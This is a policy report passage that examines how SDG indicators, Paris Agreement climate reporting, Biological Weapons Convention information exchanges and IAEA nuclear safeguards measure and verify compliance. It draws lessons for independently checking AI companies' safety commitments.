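Indicator 16.1.2 is the number of conflict-related deaths per 100,000 people, by sex, age and cause. Civil society groups helped get it onto the list, and it began in Tier III. It was an unusually difficult case because armies and governments at war often have reasons to hide the deaths they cause.

The custodian is the UN's human rights office (OHCHR), which described how it developed the method in a work plan from mid-2018. At the first consultation, in Paris in July 2016, statisticians and conflict researchers asked OHCHR to define a conflict-related death and to avoid counting the same death again as a homicide. In January 2017, a second group of experts recommended including people whom war kills indirectly. OHCHR then surveyed how governments, UN missions and charities were recording casualties, and presented a draft method in September 2017.

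The draft divided the count into three circles. The first contains documented direct deaths, such as those of a family killed when their house was shelled, whose names, ages and date of death a local charity has recorded. The second contains undocumented direct deaths, which statisticians estimate from surveys. The third contains indirect deaths, such as that of a diabetic who dies because the fighting has closed the only clinic.

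OHCHR planned a pilot for late 2018 and a possible request to move the indicator out of Tier III in March 2019. The indicator had left by March 2020, since the tier was then empty. The first data appeared in the UN Secretary-General's annual report in 2020, according to Every Casualty Counts' *SDG indicator 16.1.2 and OHCHR Guidance on Casualty Recording*. About four years had passed between the first consultation and the first published figures.

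The office has published figures regularly since then. It recorded at least 48,384 people killed in 2024, most of them civilians, according to UN Geneva's *Civilian deaths in conflict are surging, warns UN human rights office* (2025), and it released a further update in June 2026. The total is a minimum because it covers only recorded deaths. If fighting drives the recorders out of a region, the count there can fall while more people die. Methods for measuring indirect deaths are still under development.

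The office had surveyed existing practice and concluded that no single source would be enough. The indicator needed both official and unofficial records, and an independent body to judge how reliable each source was. Few other parts of the SDG system come so close to independent verification.

### The gaps that remain

The global SDG database grew from 330,000 data points in 2016 to more than three million by 2025. A decade ago, half of the indicators had no data, and now nearly all have some. But the data for an indicator may come from only one survey in one year, which cannot show whether anything is improving. Thirty of the 169 targets have no trend data even at the global level.

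Coverage also varies greatly by subject. According to the IAEG-SDGs review, almost 70% of the indicators have good coverage, but for gender equality, cities, climate action, and peace and justice, fewer than 30% have trend data, meaning at least two data points since 2015. Data on people with disabilities are even sparser.

Some gaps exist because a country lacks a household survey or the staff to run one. Others may be deliberate. The review cites research that governments may restrict data on inequality and subsidies to control how the public sees them. It argues that incomplete coverage is not in itself a failure, since a few good indicators can be worth more than many poor ones, but warns that countries should not be able to use this to avoid politically sensitive subjects. An outsider cannot tell from the database whether a gap is due to poverty or reluctance, because both appear as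 an empty cell.

### Do the indicators distort the goals?

Koerber's main complaint is that many indicators measure something other than their targets. Some are merely too narrow:

- Target 5.b is to use technology to promote the empowerment of women. The indicator is the share of people who own a mobile phone, by sex.
- Target 17.6 is to improve international cooperation on science and technology. The indicator is the number of fixed broadband subscriptions per 100 people.

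In other cases, Koerber argues, the indicator changes the goal. Target 8.9 is to promote sustainable tourism that creates jobs and supports local culture. It originally had two indicators, one for tourism's share of the economy and one for the share of tourism jobs in sustainable businesses. The second was dropped for lack of data. A country can now improve its result by building giant resorts on a protected coast, which is nearly the opposite of what the target describes. Target 17.17 covers partnerships with both business and civil society. Its indicator once counted money for both kinds, but since 2020 it has counted only public-private partnerships for infrastructure.

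These examples are hard to defend, and the review says little in their defence. It accepts that broad targets led to imprecise indicators and that some indicators still rely on proxies, but argues that the statisticians had to work with targets they had not written and could not change. It also credits the system with results including the first international methods for measuring violence against children and deaths in conflict, and calls the framework "on balance, a major achievement".

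Despite their different tones, both accounts trace the trouble to the separation between the people who wrote the targets and those who wrote the indicators. The review concludes that statisticians should have joined the political negotiations earlier. Koerber complains that politicians and the public had too little part in choosing the indicators, which gave few of them a reason to trust or use the results. Both problems could be fixed at once.

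Koerber's larger claim, that flawed indicators are an important reason for the world's slow progress, is weaker. The article analyses documents and does not compare places with better and worse indicators. Wars, debt and the pandemic would have slowed progress whatever indicators were used. Koerber also concedes that the problems are concentrated where data are poor or the subject is politically contentious, and that the indicators work fairly well for subjects such as poverty.

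The tourism case shows a risk in the tier system. If every indicator must have data by a certain date, the indicators that remain will tend to be those for which somebody was already collecting data. Keeping the jobs indicator without data would have made the database look worse, but it would also have reminded everyone what the target was about.

### What carries over to AI

AI negotiators are already repeating the SDGs' first mistake. At Seoul, ministers announced shared risk thresholds but left the numbers for later. The SDG record suggests that specialists in testing models should take part while governments are still drafting commitments. They could ask which models a commitment covers and what measurement would count as a breach. If nobody had an answer, the negotiators could still change the text.

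AI commitments also lack custodians. The OECD collects companies' reports on the Hiroshima code, but each company chooses its own tests, so two companies that both report testing a model before release may have done very different things. A custodian would write and publish one definition for all companies. It would need a steady budget and the right to publish an estimate over a company's objection, both of which SDG custodians have often lacked. Grading AI indicators by tier would let the custodian keep important but immature ones on the list.

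Delay is a greater problem for AI. If work on an indicator had started in July 2023, when the first seven developers made their White House commitments, and had taken as long as OHCHR's work on conflict deaths, the first figures would appear in mid-2027. By then, the models the indicator was designed for would be several generations old. A custodian of AI indicators would have to publish rough methods early and correct them while they were in use.

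The biggest difference between the SDGs and AI safety commitments is in what the parties want. The SDGs are aspirations, and countries report on them voluntarily. Most governments are willing to be measured, at least on subjects where the figures help them plan, raise money or show off a success. The United States now actively opposes the goals, but does so openly. A government that dislikes an indicator can withhold the data with little consequence, so it has less need to falsify them, though some official statistics are false. The custodians' job is mostly to help willing countries count better, and the system has no inspectors.

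A frontier developer that has broken its own safety threshold has a reason to hide it, because it may lose customers or face regulators if anyone finds out. If a custodian applied the Tier I standard to the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments, ten of them could report nothing and the indicator would still count as having good data. The companies with something to hide would be the most likely to report nothing, and a single dangerous release could matter more than nineteen careful ones. Missing reports might be tolerable for an average such as the vaccination rate, where they would shift the total somewhat.

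The people who collect data on AI safety would also be less independent than those who collect it for the Sustainable Development Goals. National statistical offices subscribe to UN principles meant to protect them from political interference, even if some governments ignore those principles. A company's own staff would count its safety tests. An indicator for AI would therefore need what OHCHR sought for conflict deaths: evidence from several sources that do not depend on the party under suspicion, and someone independent to judge it.

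## How do climate transparency rules check national reports?

Countries report on the Sustainable Development Goals voluntarily, but most of the 194 members of the Paris Agreement of 2015 have a legal duty to report progress on their climate pledges. The reporting rules apply to rich and poor countries alike. Each member decides how ambitious to make its own pledge, called a "nationally determined contribution", and the agreement does not oblige it to reach the target.

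Governments agreed on most of the climate transparency rules, called the enhanced transparency framework, at Katowice, Poland, in 2018. According to *The Enhanced Transparency Framework*, by the American think tank C2ES, a country counts its emissions and publishes a report every two years. A team of outside experts then reviews the report, and other governments question the country about it.

### Counting and reporting

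Every country has to count its greenhouse gases with the 2006 guidelines of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. For most of the count, a country multiplies the amount of an activity by an emission factor, which is the amount of gas that one unit of the activity releases. If a country has a million cattle and each belches 50 kilograms of methane a year, it reports 50,000 tonnes of methane. The common rules treat a tonne of methane as equivalent to 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the herd adds 1.4 million tonnes to the national total. A country with little data can use the IPCC's default factors, while one with more resources develops its own.

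Every country enters its results in the same standard tables. If a country doesn't report a number for a cell, it enters a code for the reason: "NO" if the activity does not occur there, "NE" if nobody estimated it, or "C" if the figure is confidential. The SDG database just leaves such cells empty. Reviewers can also check the codes, and a country that switches from a number to "NE" has to explain why.

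Besides this inventory, the biennial report covers progress towards the country's pledge and any money or technology it has given to poorer countries. Poorer countries may list what they have received and what they still need. A chapter on adapting to climate change is optional.

Each country chooses the indicators for its own pledge. The European Union uses its economy's total emissions. China's pledges include one on carbon dioxide per unit of economic output, an indicator that can improve while emissions rise. If an economy grows by 50% and its emissions per unit of output fall by 25%, its emissions rise by 12.5% (1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125).

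This freedom was probably needed to get everyone to join, but it makes pledges hard to compare and hasn't made reporting easier. In UNFCCC's *Experience and challenges related to implementing Article 13 of the Paris Agreement* (2026), a synthesis by the UN climate secretariat, more than 20 developing countries said that a lack of standard indicators and data made it difficult to track their own pledges. The experts who lead the reviews met in May 2026 and could not agree on how to consider progress on the indicators that countries had picked, according to UNFCCC's *Conclusions from the 3rd meeting of lead reviewers of biennial transparency reports* (2026).

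### Allowances for poorer countries

Developing countries that lack capacity may use "flexibility provisions", which relax particular rules. For example, a country may report three greenhouse gases instead of seven, or submit an inventory that is three years old instead of two. The country must explain which capacity it lacks and estimate when it can meet the full rule. The poorest countries and small island states have a broader exemption and may report whenever they choose.

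The country alone decides whether it needs the flexibility provisions. It also sets its own date for improvement, and the rules don't penalise it for missing that date. Even so, some governments treat the provisions as temporary. One told the secretariat that it would use its expert review to rely on them less over time.

The practitioners who compile the reports mostly like the arrangement. *Lessons Learned from first Biennial Transparency Reports* (2025), published by the German development agency GIZ, summarises a workshop of about 80 of them from 37 countries. They said that flexibility had allowed countries with limited capacity to produce a complete report. Without it, some of those countries might have reported nothing.

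### The first round

The first reports were due by 31 December 2024, and 88 countries met the deadline. According to UNFCCC's *BTR Review Newsletter* (2025), another 22 had reported by the end of September 2025. By 5 June 2026, developing countries alone had submitted 91 reports, including 27 from the poorest countries and small islands.

The most recent totals come from the UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft decision from the November 2026 climate summit in Antalya. Governments did not adopt the draft, as the UN's climate chief confirmed in *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery* (Stiell, 2026), but this does not affect the totals.

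| Stage | Earlier count | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First reports submitted | 88 by 31 December 2024 | 140 |
| Expert reviews held | 84 by 10 July 2026 | 112 |
| Countries in the questioning stage | 49 by 10 July 2026 | 80 |

By July, 105 of the 119 countries with a firm duty to report had submitted everything required, according to the Paris Agreement's compliance committee (PAICC, *Report on the 17th meeting of the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance*, 2026). That is a high rate for a system in which many countries were writing such a report for the first time.

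The reviews are much slower. The second reports are due on 31 December 2026, and in mid-November about 28 of the first reports were still unreviewed. UNFCCC's *Second Biennial Transparency Reports* (2026) listed no complete second report on 20 May, only the emissions inventories that developed countries file every April. The first reports generally covered emissions up to 2022, so some countries will answer questions in 2027 about emissions from five years earlier.

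### What reviewers may conclude

Lebanon's review shows how narrow the reviewers' task is. A team reviewed the country's first report in Bonn from 9 to 13 March 2026, and UNFCCC's *Report on the technical expert review of the first biennial transparency report* of Lebanon presents the results. It also lists the help Lebanon needs to report better, which the team and the government worked out together. Reviewers list such needs only for developing countries.

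Lebanon pledged to keep its 2030 emissions 20% below a "business as usual" projection by its own efforts, and 31% below with foreign support. The table shows who may answer the obvious questions about such a pledge.

| Question | Who may answer it |
|---|---|
| Did the country fill in the required tables and follow the common methods? | The reviewers |
| How do its actual emissions compare with its business-as-usual baseline? | The reviewers |
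| Did it receive the support on which the 31% target depends? | The country itself |
| Does it really need the flexibility it used? | The country itself |
| Do its own forecasts show it missing the target? | The country may publish them, but reviewers may not use them to judge progress |
| Is a 20% cut enough? | Nobody in the review |

The team makes a "recommendation" if a country breaks a mandatory reporting rule and offers an "encouragement" if it leaves out something optional. The team may not make political judgements or say whether a pledge, a policy or an amount of aid is adequate.

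The row on foreign support reflects guidance that the lead reviewers agreed in May 2026, two months after the Lebanese review. If a government reports that it did not receive all the support it needed, reviewers do not consider the conditional target unless the government asks them to. Forecasts "shall not be used to assess progress" unless a country has chosen one as its baseline. A government could therefore publish a forecast that it will miss its 2030 target by half, and the reviewers could check only whether the forecast was in the right format.

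One reason for this caution is that forecasts are often wrong. Another is that a government that expected reviewers to use its forecast against it would publish a more optimistic one. But even the permitted comparison can mislead. Lebanon's economy has shrunk drastically since 2019, and a shrinking economy burns less fuel, so the country's emissions could fall well below the baseline without any climate policy.

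### Questions from other governments

After the expert review, a country answers written questions from other governments and then presents its report at a public session. Only governments may ask questions. If a country is more than a year late with its report, the secretariat arranges for it to take part anyway, using whatever other documents exist.

Some people at the GIZ workshop doubted that these sessions added much to the expert review, and someone suggested that the questioners bring "positive vibes". Another participant considered the sessions among the best parts of the UN's mid-year climate talks because they focus on what countries are doing.

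The last resort is the compliance committee, which describes itself as "non-adversarial and non-punitive". In 2025 it opened 208 cases over missing pledges and reports, according to UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026). C2ES noted that roughly 59 were still pending by August 2026. Letters and reminders may have helped close the others, though some of those governments were probably just late and would have reported anyway.

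Twelve countries had not answered any of the committee's messages by July. The committee's members could not agree whether to publish the countries' names, so they invited them to a consultation and postponed the decision until the next meeting.

The committee has even less power over a report that is wrong. It may take up "significant and persistent inconsistencies" with the reporting rules, but only if the country consents. It has not yet decided what counts as significant or persistent, and persistence is hard to show when each country has submitted only one report.

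### What satellites found

Reviewers work from a country's own figures, so they can find a missing table or a multiplication error but are much less likely to find a gas leak that nobody recorded. Scientists can look for leaks without relying on those figures because the gas ends up in the air.

*National quantifications of methane emissions from fuel exploitation using high resolution inversions of satellite observations* (Shen, Jacob and colleagues, 2023) estimates these emissions by country for most of the world. It uses 22 months of data, from May 2018 to February 2020, from TROPOMI, an instrument on a European satellite. Methane absorbs certain wavelengths of sunlight, so the instrument can estimate how much of the gas lies between the ground and space. The researchers started with a map of likely emissions and used a model of the winds to calculate what the satellite should have measured.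 They then adjusted the map until the calculation matched the observations. This procedure is called an inversion because it works backwards from the gas in the air to its source.

One estimate put the oil and gas industry's methane emissions at 62.7 million tonnes a year, 30% more than the total of about 48 million tonnes in countries' reports to the UN. The margin of error was 11.5 million tonnes either way, so even the lowest figure in the range, 51.2 million, was above the reported total. Most of the difference came from a few large emitters, including the United States, Russia, Venezuela and Turkmenistan.

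This does not prove that anyone lied. The data predate the first Paris reports, and some developing countries' figures were years old. Clouds also block the satellite's view, and where an oil field lies near a coal mine or a swamp, how the method divides emissions between them depends partly on the starting map.

An earlier American study helps explain how an honest inventory can be so far off. Alvarez, Zavala-Araiza and colleagues (2018), in *Assessment of methane emissions from the U.S. oil and gas supply chain*, measured emissions on the ground at individual facilities and checked the results against aircraft measurements over areas that produced about 30% of the country's gas. They estimated that the industry emitted 13 million tonnes of methane in 2015, about 60% more than in the official inventory. The inventory was probably too low because its methods missed emissions from equipment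 that was not working normally. For example, a standard emission factor for a storage tank will underestimate emissions if someone has left the hatch open. Expert teams had reviewed American inventories under older UN rules for years, but checking the calculations would not have revealed an open hatch.

Records give better estimates for carbon dioxide from fuel, because burning a tonne of coal releases a fairly predictable amount of the gas, and companies and tax offices already track how much fuel people buy. This carbon dioxide is hard to measure from outside because it mixes in the air with much larger flows from plants and oceans. Outside measurement is therefore most valuable where the inventory relies on assumptions about how equipment behaves.

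### Does universal reporting help?

Supporters of the framework say it builds countries' capacity and their trust in one another. There is decent evidence that it builds capacity. According to GIZ, many developing countries published a comprehensive inventory document for the first time, and several made their first emissions forecasts. More than 20 countries told the UN secretariat that the work had improved how their ministries coordinate and how they track their pledges.

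It is less clear how long this will last. Many of the same countries relied heavily on foreign consultants and a few trained staff paid from short-term project grants. UNFCCC's *Problems, constraints, lessons learned and capacity-building needs in preparing national communications* (2026) examined the latest reports from 157 developing countries, 149 of which described problems with their inventories, most often a lack of good data. Governments have some incentive to emphasise such problems, because donors use the lists to help decide where to send money. Similarly, most of the praise comes from people who are paid to prepare the reports.

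There is little evidence that governments trust each other more after reading each other's tables. None of these documents includes a measurement of this, and the methane studies suggest that some of the numbers are not yet very reliable.

Full reporting does not by itself reduce warming. Critics rightly point out that a country can report in full and still miss its pledge, and it can also meet a pledge that was too weak to matter. Climate Action Tracker, a group of independent analysts, estimates in its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) that current policies would lead to 2.7°C of warming by 2100. If governments met all their targets for 2030 and 2035, the figure would be 2.6°C.

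But the reports let other people compare a country's pledge with its own account of its progress, and make the judgements that reviewers are not allowed to make. For example, *G20 Countries Have Submitted Climate Progress Reports for the First Time* (Elliott, 2026) used them to examine whether the world's largest economies are on track. The 109 reports in the UN's 2025 synthesis came from countries with about 75% of global emissions, according to Sustainability Magazine's *COP30*.

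### What AI could borrow

The standard table is the easiest part of the climate rules to copy. Companies that report on their AI safety commitments could fill in one row for each frontier model, with columns for the compute used in training, the dangerous abilities they tested for, the version of each test, the time and tools the testers had, the scores, and the company's threshold on that day. They would also need codes to distinguish blank cells that mean "not tested", "tested but secret for security reasons" or "not applicable", because at present a company can omit a result without saying which of these applies.

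The table should also specify the indicators. The Paris Agreement let 194 countries choose their own because their economies differ widely and many would not have accepted anything else. The twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments make fairly similar products, so one set of tests could work for most of them.

Outside expert review is also worth copying, but reviewers need a broader mandate. They should be allowed to write that a company exceeded its own threshold, since that is a question of fact and not a political judgement. The review must also come much sooner than in the Paris system, where three or four years can pass between a country's emissions and the review of its report.

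Some claims in an AI report could be checked against records, as fuel sales can, while others would be harder to verify, like estimates of methane leaks. Data centres record chip-hours and electricity use, so reviewers could catch many errors in a company's compute figures by checking documents. A claim that a model's safeguards work is closer to an emission factor, because it assumes that the safeguards will behave in use as they did in the company's tests. Reviewers would have to attack the model themselves to find failures that those tests missed.

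Small companies and new signatories may need allowances, as poor countries do. A start-up with 30 employees might skip the most expensive tests for a year if it says which ones and why. The end date should be binding, unlike the dates in the Paris reports, so that any test still missing the next day counts as a breach. A company whose models are as dangerous as those of its largest rivals should get no allowance, however small it is.

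The rules should also specify in advance what happens to a company that does not answer. If they require the reviewing body to publish the name of any company that is 90 days late, nobody has to vote on whether to name it, and the company knows from the start when it would be named.

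## How does arms control set a standard for detecting violations?

Reviewers under the Paris Agreement mostly take a country's figures as given. Countries that give up weapons usually want stronger checks, because a rival that cheats in secret could gain a decisive advantage. But arms control treaties differ greatly in how much checking they allow. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, governments send each other yearly reports that nobody verifies. Under nuclear safeguards, governments declare their nuclear material, and inspectors measure some of it to check the declaration.

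### Reports that nobody checks

The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 and forbids its 189 members from developing, making or keeping biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A four-person support unit in a UN office in Geneva helps members with their paperwork, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025).

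In 1986, the members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to exchange information every year to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". These reports, called confidence-building measures, are due each 15 April for the previous calendar year. The forms cover laboratories and biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks of disease, scientific publications, relevant laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine factories.

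Participation has risen. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), a bulletin by the analyst Richard Guthrie, counts 106 returns in 2023, a record 113 in 2024, and 101 by mid-August 2025. By 12 September 2025, the support unit had received 108 and expected to pass the record. The number of members that had never filed a report fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025, according to the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025), an automatic transcript of a meeting in Geneva.

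These counts give little indication of what the reports contain, because a country that submits a single form, or ticks a box for "nothing new to declare", still counts as having taken part. Most reports are closed to the public. *BWC Confidence-Building Measures* (2024), an interview study, found that only 31 of the 104 reports it counted for 2023 (30%) were public. In August 2025 the share was 35%. Governments can read all the reports, but few do so regularly. When the support unit surveyed about 60 officials at a workshop in late 2024, 29% said they never looked at other countries' reports, 30% hardly ever, 34% sometimes and 7% regularly.

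The interview study covered 53 experts, 38 of whom worked on or with national delegations. Many still considered the reports useful, partly because officials have to find out which laboratories their own country has and who runs them in order to fill in the forms. Some also discover gaps in their country's laws. These benefits have little to do with reassuring other countries.

The experts thought less of the reports as evidence of compliance. They worried about errors and omissions, some of them deliberate, and expected governments to leave out anything incriminating. Nobody has the job of checking a report or asking its author to explain a discrepancy. Some experts wanted a way to do this, but feared that governments would see it as an accusation and stop reporting. They also found the forms out of date. The size of a laboratory used to be a reasonable sign of what it could do, but scientists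 can now use a small room for some work that once required large-scale production.

A state's own reports are weak evidence that it is complying. The Soviet Union took part in the Biological Weapons Convention's information exchange from 1987 while secretly developing anthrax and smallpox as weapons on an enormous scale. Its reports did not mention the programme, which Russia acknowledged only in 1992.

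Daniel Feakes, head of the Biological Weapons Convention's support unit, told delegates at the Geneva meeting that the reports were not a substitute for verification and had not been designed to assess compliance. Members tried to negotiate a binding protocol with verification in the 1990s. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting* (2025) recalls that the talks stopped in 2001 after the United States said it could not agree to the result. A new working group has been discussing the subject since 2023, and its last scheduled session opens on 7 December 2026. The group decides by consensus, so one country can block the outcome. In August, the United States was still raising questions about the words "legally binding" in the passages on verification, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

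Guthrie also points out that biological weapons have not spread as widely as many people feared, and partly credits the convention. That may be right, but the yearly reports can't show it, since a country with a secret programme could file the same report as one without.

### Working backwards from a bomb

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under the agency's standard agreement, the inspections are meant to ensure "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" from peaceful uses, and to deter it. Diversion means taking material that a country has declared, such as fuel for a power station, and using it for something else.

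This wording was hardly more precise than the Seoul commitments on AI. It did not specify how much material was significant or how quickly a diversion had to be detected for detection to be timely. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) describes how a group of technical advisers worked for several years to put numbers on these terms, which they proposed in 1977. They started from the harm of a country building one nuclear bomb and worked backwards to what inspectors would have to notice.

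The International Atomic Energy Agency's standard starts with a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which the agency can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, it is enough to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the explosion. Ordinary reactor fuel contains a much smaller share of this isotope and would need further enrichment, so its threshold is higher.

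The next number, the conversion time, is how long a country would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a bomb. The IAEA (2022) estimates it in its glossary of safeguards terms, assuming that the country has already built the necessary factories, practised the process, and assembled the rest of the bomb. The timeliness goal is the agency's target for how quickly its inspectors should detect a diversion, and it determines how often they visit. The table gives the goals from the edition of the glossary that Cochran quotes, for countries where the agency has not ruled out secret nuclear activities.

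| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in fresh compounds, such as oxides | Same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | Same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |
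| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The goal allows more time to detect a diversion of used fuel, because the fuel is dangerously radioactive and a country has to separate the plutonium from it chemically before it can make a bomb. If inspectors visited a store of plutonium metal only once a year, they might arrive eleven months after a diversion, and a bomb could have been ready for ten of those months.

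The last number is the detection probability, the chance that inspectors will detect a diversion of one significant quantity if it occurs. The glossary lists 20%, 50% and 90% as common levels for planning. Measurement errors can also cause false alarms, and the agency usually keeps the chance of one at around 1%. Even a modest chance of detection may be enough to deter a government that has a lot to lose, but the IAEA concedes that deterrence is essentially impossible to quantify.

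### How many containers should inspectors open?

The significant quantity and the detection probability together determine how much inspectors need to check. Suppose a country declares a store of 200 sealed containers, each holding 0.8 kilograms of plutonium. To obtain 8 kilograms, it would have to empty ten of them and fill them with something else. The inspectors open some of the containers at random.

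Let N be the number of containers, d the number that the country has to falsify, and n the number that the inspectors open. The first falsified container escapes if it is among the N − n that stay closed, which has a probability of (N − n)/N. If it escapes, N − 1 containers remain, of which N − n − 1 stay closed, so the second escapes with a probability of (N − n − 1)/(N − 1). The probability β that the inspectors miss all d of them is the product of d such fractions:

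β = (N − n)/N × (N − n − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − n − d + 1)/(N − d + 1)

If d is small compared with N, the fractions are nearly equal, and each is close to the first one, which is the same as 1 − n/N. This gives a simpler version:

β ≈ (1 − n/N)^d

Taking the d-th root of both sides and solving for n gives the usual formula for the sample size:

n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

For a 90% chance of detection, β is 0.1. With N = 200 and d = 10, the tenth root of 0.1 is about 0.794, so n = 200 × 0.206, or just over 41, and the inspectors open 42 containers. If each container held 8 kilograms, the country would need to empty only one, and the inspectors would have to open 180.

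| Detection probability | Containers to open if ten are false | Containers to open if one is false |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 40 |
| 50% | 14 | 100 |
| 90% | 42 | 180 |

The approximation can call for more samples than necessary, because each fraction in the exact product is slightly smaller than the one before it. In the example with ten false containers, 41 samples would have been enough. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that for all cases relevant to safeguards, the exact method requires the same number of samples or up to three fewer.

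The formula also assumes that an inspector who opens a false container always notices. Real instruments make errors, and a country could exploit them by taking a little from many containers instead of everything from a few. Bevill, Krieger and colleagues explain how the IAEA allows for this in *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*. Inspectors treat an item as false if it measures more than three standard deviations below the declared amount, so an instrument with a standard deviation of 15% will usually miss a shortfall of less than 45%. A method with a standard deviation of 0.1% can detect tiny shortfalls, but inspectors use methods that precise on only a few items. The statisticians calculate the detection probability for many possible ways of cheating and report the lowest, which assumes that the cheater chose the best plan.

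Inspectors can have a surprisingly low chance of detecting a diversion of nuclear material. Bevill and colleagues modeled a hypothetical but realistic enrichment plant with 1,800 cylinders of uranium, of which inspectors measure 137. The cheater's best plan is to take nearly all the material from one cylinder of enriched uranium and the rest from the depleted uranium. Inspectors measure 44 of the 500 enriched cylinders, so they have an 8.8% chance of choosing the empty one. Measuring the depleted uranium as well raises their overall chance of detecting the diversion to only 11.2%.

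Most organisations would be uncomfortable publishing such a figure, but a government can use it to judge how much to rely on an inspection report that finds no violations, and whether to pay for more inspectors.

### Are the numbers too generous?

Cochran, a physicist at the American environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council, argues that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are about eight times too large. The group estimates that a country with advanced skills could make a one-kiloton bomb from 1 kilogram of plutonium and a 20-kiloton bomb, roughly as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb, from 3 kilograms.

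Accepting this criticism would mean far more inspection work. If the significant quantity were 1 kilogram, a country would need to empty only two of the containers, which hold 0.8 kilograms each. Inspectors would then have to open 137 containers instead of 42 to have the same 90% chance of detecting the removal.

Cochran also considers the timeliness goals too long. Workers at Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less, which fits the agency's estimate of 7 to 10 days for metal. The detection goal for metal is one month, so a country could finish the parts about three weeks before the deadline. Even detection within 7 to 10 days would leave diplomats no chance to intervene. According to Cochran, a lack of money and resistance from member countries have also kept inspections less frequent than the goals require.

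Some plants handle so much material that ordinary measurement errors could hide a diversion. A small plant that processes 80 tonnes of used fuel a year would separate about 800 kilograms of plutonium. Cochran puts the usual discrepancy in such a plant's accounts at 0.5 to 1%, which is 4 to 8 kilograms, or up to one significant quantity. At a commercial plant ten times the size, the discrepancy would be 40 to 80 kilograms a year.

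Defenders of the numbers can reply that the agency never offered them as a guarantee. Cochran acknowledges that it adopted them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements. According to the IAEA glossary, significant quantities allow for material unavoidably lost in processing. The conversion times are also pessimistic in one respect, because they assume that a country has every factory and every other part of a bomb ready in advance, which few countries would.

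This answers some of the criticism. Cochran's table gives 6 kilograms of plutonium for a 20-kiloton bomb built by a country with little skill. If that country lost a quarter of its material in the process, it would need 8 kilograms, which is the agency's figure. The figure is therefore reasonable for a beginner's first large bomb, but too high for a skilled country or a smaller weapon. The reply is less convincing on timing, because a country that prepared everything else first would have the bomb's parts before the monthly inspection, and inspectors could only report what had already happened.

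Cochran concludes that no inspection schedule can solve this problem and that countries without nuclear weapons should not have such materials or the plants that produce them. Many governments with nuclear power industries would reject that. But Cochran identifies a real limit of verification: finding a violation helps only if someone still has time to act on it.

### What was not on the list

A more basic weakness of sampling is that inspectors can choose at random only from a list written by the country under inspection. They could check every item on it and still miss anything the country did not declare.

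Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly checked its declared reactor fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found all of it in place. After the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors with much wider powers, granted by the UN Security Council, found that Iraq had been secretly working on uranium enrichment at other sites and in buildings at Tuwaitha that the earlier inspectors had not visited. More frequent checks of the declared fuel would not have revealed this work. Iraq had also begun preparing to extract the highly enriched uranium from that fuel for a bomb, but the war interrupted the plan.

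In 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single round of work in 1990. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste and wiped surfaces in the plant for traces. Separated plutonium slowly decays into other elements, so its composition shows roughly when it was separated. The samples pointed to several rounds of work over about three years, and the waste did not match the plutonium. The inspectors could tell that the declaration was wrong, but not whether it left out grams or kilograms of plutonium.

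American satellite photographs showed two undeclared sites that appeared to hold more waste. In February 1993, the agency demanded a special inspection, which its ordinary agreements already allowed when a country's information was inadequate. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the treaty. On 1 April, the agency's board found North Korea in non-compliance. The inspectors had detected a false declaration within a year, but they could not force their way into the sites.

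These two cases led the agency to start a reform programme in 1993. Until then, inspectors had concentrated on whether a declaration was correct, meaning that the declared material was where the country said it was. The reformers also wanted them to check whether it was complete. Some of the changes needed new legal powers, and in 1997 the agency's board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, to provide those powers.

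A country that adopts the protocol has to report its uranium mines, some of its nuclear waste and its plans for future facilities, as well as its stocks of nuclear material. Inspectors may visit more places at short notice. They can also take environmental samples, which had proved useful in North Korea. Enrichment plants tend to release tiny particles of uranium, and a laboratory can tell from a few of them whether a plant has been enriching uranium beyond the declared level.

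If inspectors find no sign of diversion or of undeclared activity in such a country, the agency can draw what it calls the "broader conclusion" that all the country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It first did so in 1999. Since then it has increasingly planned inspections for each country as a whole. Its analysts map the routes, including secret ones, that the country could take to acquire material for a bomb, and put more effort into the more important steps.

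The probability of detecting an unknown building can't be calculated in the same way as for a store of 200 containers, because the number of places to check, N, is unknown. The broader conclusion therefore rests on a search that found nothing, and is only as reliable as that search. Some facilities are very hard to find. Cochran quotes the physicist Marvin Miller's estimate that a secret centrifuge plant able to make one bomb's worth of uranium a year could fit into about 500 square metres, slightly more than a basketball court, and use less than 100 kilowatts of power.

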